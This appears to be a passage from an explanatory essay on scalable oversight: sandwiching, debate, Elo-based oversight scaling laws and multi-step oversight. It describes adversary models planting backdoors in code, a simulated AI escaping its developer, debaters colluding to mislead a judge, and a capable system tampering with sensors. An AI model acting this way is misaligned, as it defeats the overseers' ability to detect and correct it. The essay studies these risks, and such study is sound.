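A commenter on the published post argued that people already have plenty of evidence about sandwiching, because businesses face the same problem all the time. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what they want but little about law, while the lawyer who drafts it doesn't know what the owner wants. The expert in this analogy is an owner who is also an expert in contract law. The commenter expected this person to end up with a much better contract than the owner and lawyer would produce together, and thought that centuries of trying had produced no good solution. Product designers who depend on engineers are in a similar position to the owner.

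The comparison is a good reason to doubt that clever instructions will solve the problem. It also describes the owner's difficulty well, since someone who cannot judge a contract may not know which questions to ask. But it rests on general experience, and the commenter gave no measurements of how much worse the ordinary owner's contract is.

The comparison also leaves out things that overseers can do with a model but not with a lawyer. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering its earlier answers, have two copies argue against each other, or retrain it. But professional rules, reputations and courts constrain lawyers, and other lawyers can check their work. Much of the owner's protection comes from these other experts, whom overseers of a superhuman model would not have.

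If the commenter is right, sandwiching will be hard even where experts exist. Cotra's argument about moving beyond experts could still hold, but there would be few successful methods to apply it to. When a reader of one of her later, gloomier posts asked whether she had changed her mind, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

### What happens as the gap grows

If oversight declines gradually as the gap widens, experiments with gaps of different sizes should show it. The five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* allow a rough first check. Adding a critic helped when the stronger model solved 8.5, 31.7 or 50 percentage points more of the problems than the judge, but not when it solved 8.7 or 13.2 points more. The size of the gap alone therefore did not predict whether the critic would help. The comparison also mixes tasks, since the two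 largest gaps came from puzzles and the others from programming.

The same paper mentions an earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues that could explain why the pattern is not simple. Larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but they are also better critics. Whether oversight gets harder depends on whether the difficulty of criticising answers grows faster than the models' skill at criticising them.

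Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with up to 14 language models. They wanted numerical estimates of how often oversight fails, because regulators already require them for other dangerous technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. They treated oversight as a game in which an adversary tries to get past an overseer, and had the models play against one another in both roles.

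To score the games, they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the adversary has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to about 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to about 9% if the overseer is rated 400 points lower.

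Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary in each game, plus a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues plotted the game ratings against the general ones. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when the model can't play any better. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the results broadly followed this pattern.

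They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Whose skill rises with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | Both, the overseer's faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | Choose between two debaters | The overseer's | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the adversary planted in a program | Both, the adversary's faster | 10.0 |
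| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | Mostly the overseer's | 9.4 |

In general, success falls as the overseen system becomes stronger, and the estimates are lower still at gaps above 400 points. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest of the four, but a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. A player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win, so comparing the four percentages directly makes debate look much better than it is.

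In the more encouraging debate result, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The researchers had expected the second finding because the debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on three of the four 20-question sets, but on the fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better.

### Overseeing in several steps

The percentages in the table are already based on a favourable strategy. Engels and colleagues calculated what would happen if Cotra's small step were repeated, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

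To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a weak overseer and the target system are evenly matched at some game, although the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, and both roles gain one game point per general point. Overseeing the target directly would succeed 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each would succeed 85% of the time, but all four would succeed only 52% of the time.

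Extra steps help in this example because an overseer has the advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. The researchers found that a single step works best when the adversary has the advantage, because each further step adds another chance to fail. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though the researchers acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors grow or shrink. For example, a model that deceived its overseer at the second step would be the overseer at the third.

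### What such a curve can predict

Researchers can use curves like these to compare methods within the range of models tested. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability than the adversary does. The curves can also show that a method's success falls steeply while experts can still measure it, in which case nobody should rely on the method above that level.

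A curve that stays high is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the trend may change outside the tested range. The general ratings of the models in this study ran from 1103 to 1377. A system 400 points above even the weakest model would be stronger than all of them, so the figures in the table already go beyond the data.

Predictions beyond the measured range depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose an overseer starts level with an adversary, and the adversary gains one game point for every general point while the overseer stays the same. If the trend continues in a straight line, the overseer will win 9% of the time at a gap of 400 points and 1% at 800. If the adversary stops improving at the game at 400, the overseer will still win 9% of the time at 800. Measurements that end at a gap of 274 points can't show which will happen.

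Stronger models could also learn to do something new. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, but no better at hiding them. A later model that learned to hide them would do better than the line predicts. The adversaries also deceived only because the researchers instructed them to, and the researchers note that training models to deceive would have been more realistic. Debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge, which the experiment did not allow for.

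Chatbot Arena ratings may not work for superhuman models, because they depend on which answers people prefer. If people can't tell which of two superhuman answers is better, the ratings will stop distinguishing between the models that gave them. The overseers in the study were also all models, so the curves don't show how well a human would do. Researchers could find out by having people play the same games against the same models.

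Burns and colleagues list it as an open question whether scaling laws can predict such errors across many orders of magnitude. They argue that to trust a method in high-stakes settings, researchers will need to understand when and why it works, in addition to having good benchmark results. A scaling curve is much more useful with such an explanation, because researchers can then tell which changes would break the trend.

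### Testing beyond the best experts

Cotra also suggested three ways to check a method once a model is better than everyone. The first is to repeat sandwiching, but give both the experts and the non-experts help. Leading hedge-fund analysts and ordinary people would each train a stock-picking model, using the best available assistants and tools. If the method works, the overseers' expertise should hardly matter, and the two models should behave alike. But they would also behave alike if the same assistant had misled both groups in the same way, so agreement would be less informative than disagreement.

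Her second suggestion is to wait for the outcome. Researchers could compare a model trained on people's judgments with one trained a year later on what the stocks actually did. Cotra saw this as a check for research and did not want developers to rely on outcomes permanently, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.

Her third and most speculative suggestion is to build tools that explain a superhuman model's choices and try them on AlphaGo Zero. If professional players learned to play better Go from the explanations, the tools would have conveyed something that no human knew. Cotra had set Go aside as an alignment problem because winning and losing provide a perfect training signal. One commenter thought she had dismissed it too quickly, since it is one of the few tasks on which a model beats every human. The signal is useful here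 because researchers could hide the results of games from the players, ask them to judge the program's moves with the help of the explanations, and then check their judgments against the results. This would directly test whether people can oversee a model whose concepts they don't yet have, though only in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.
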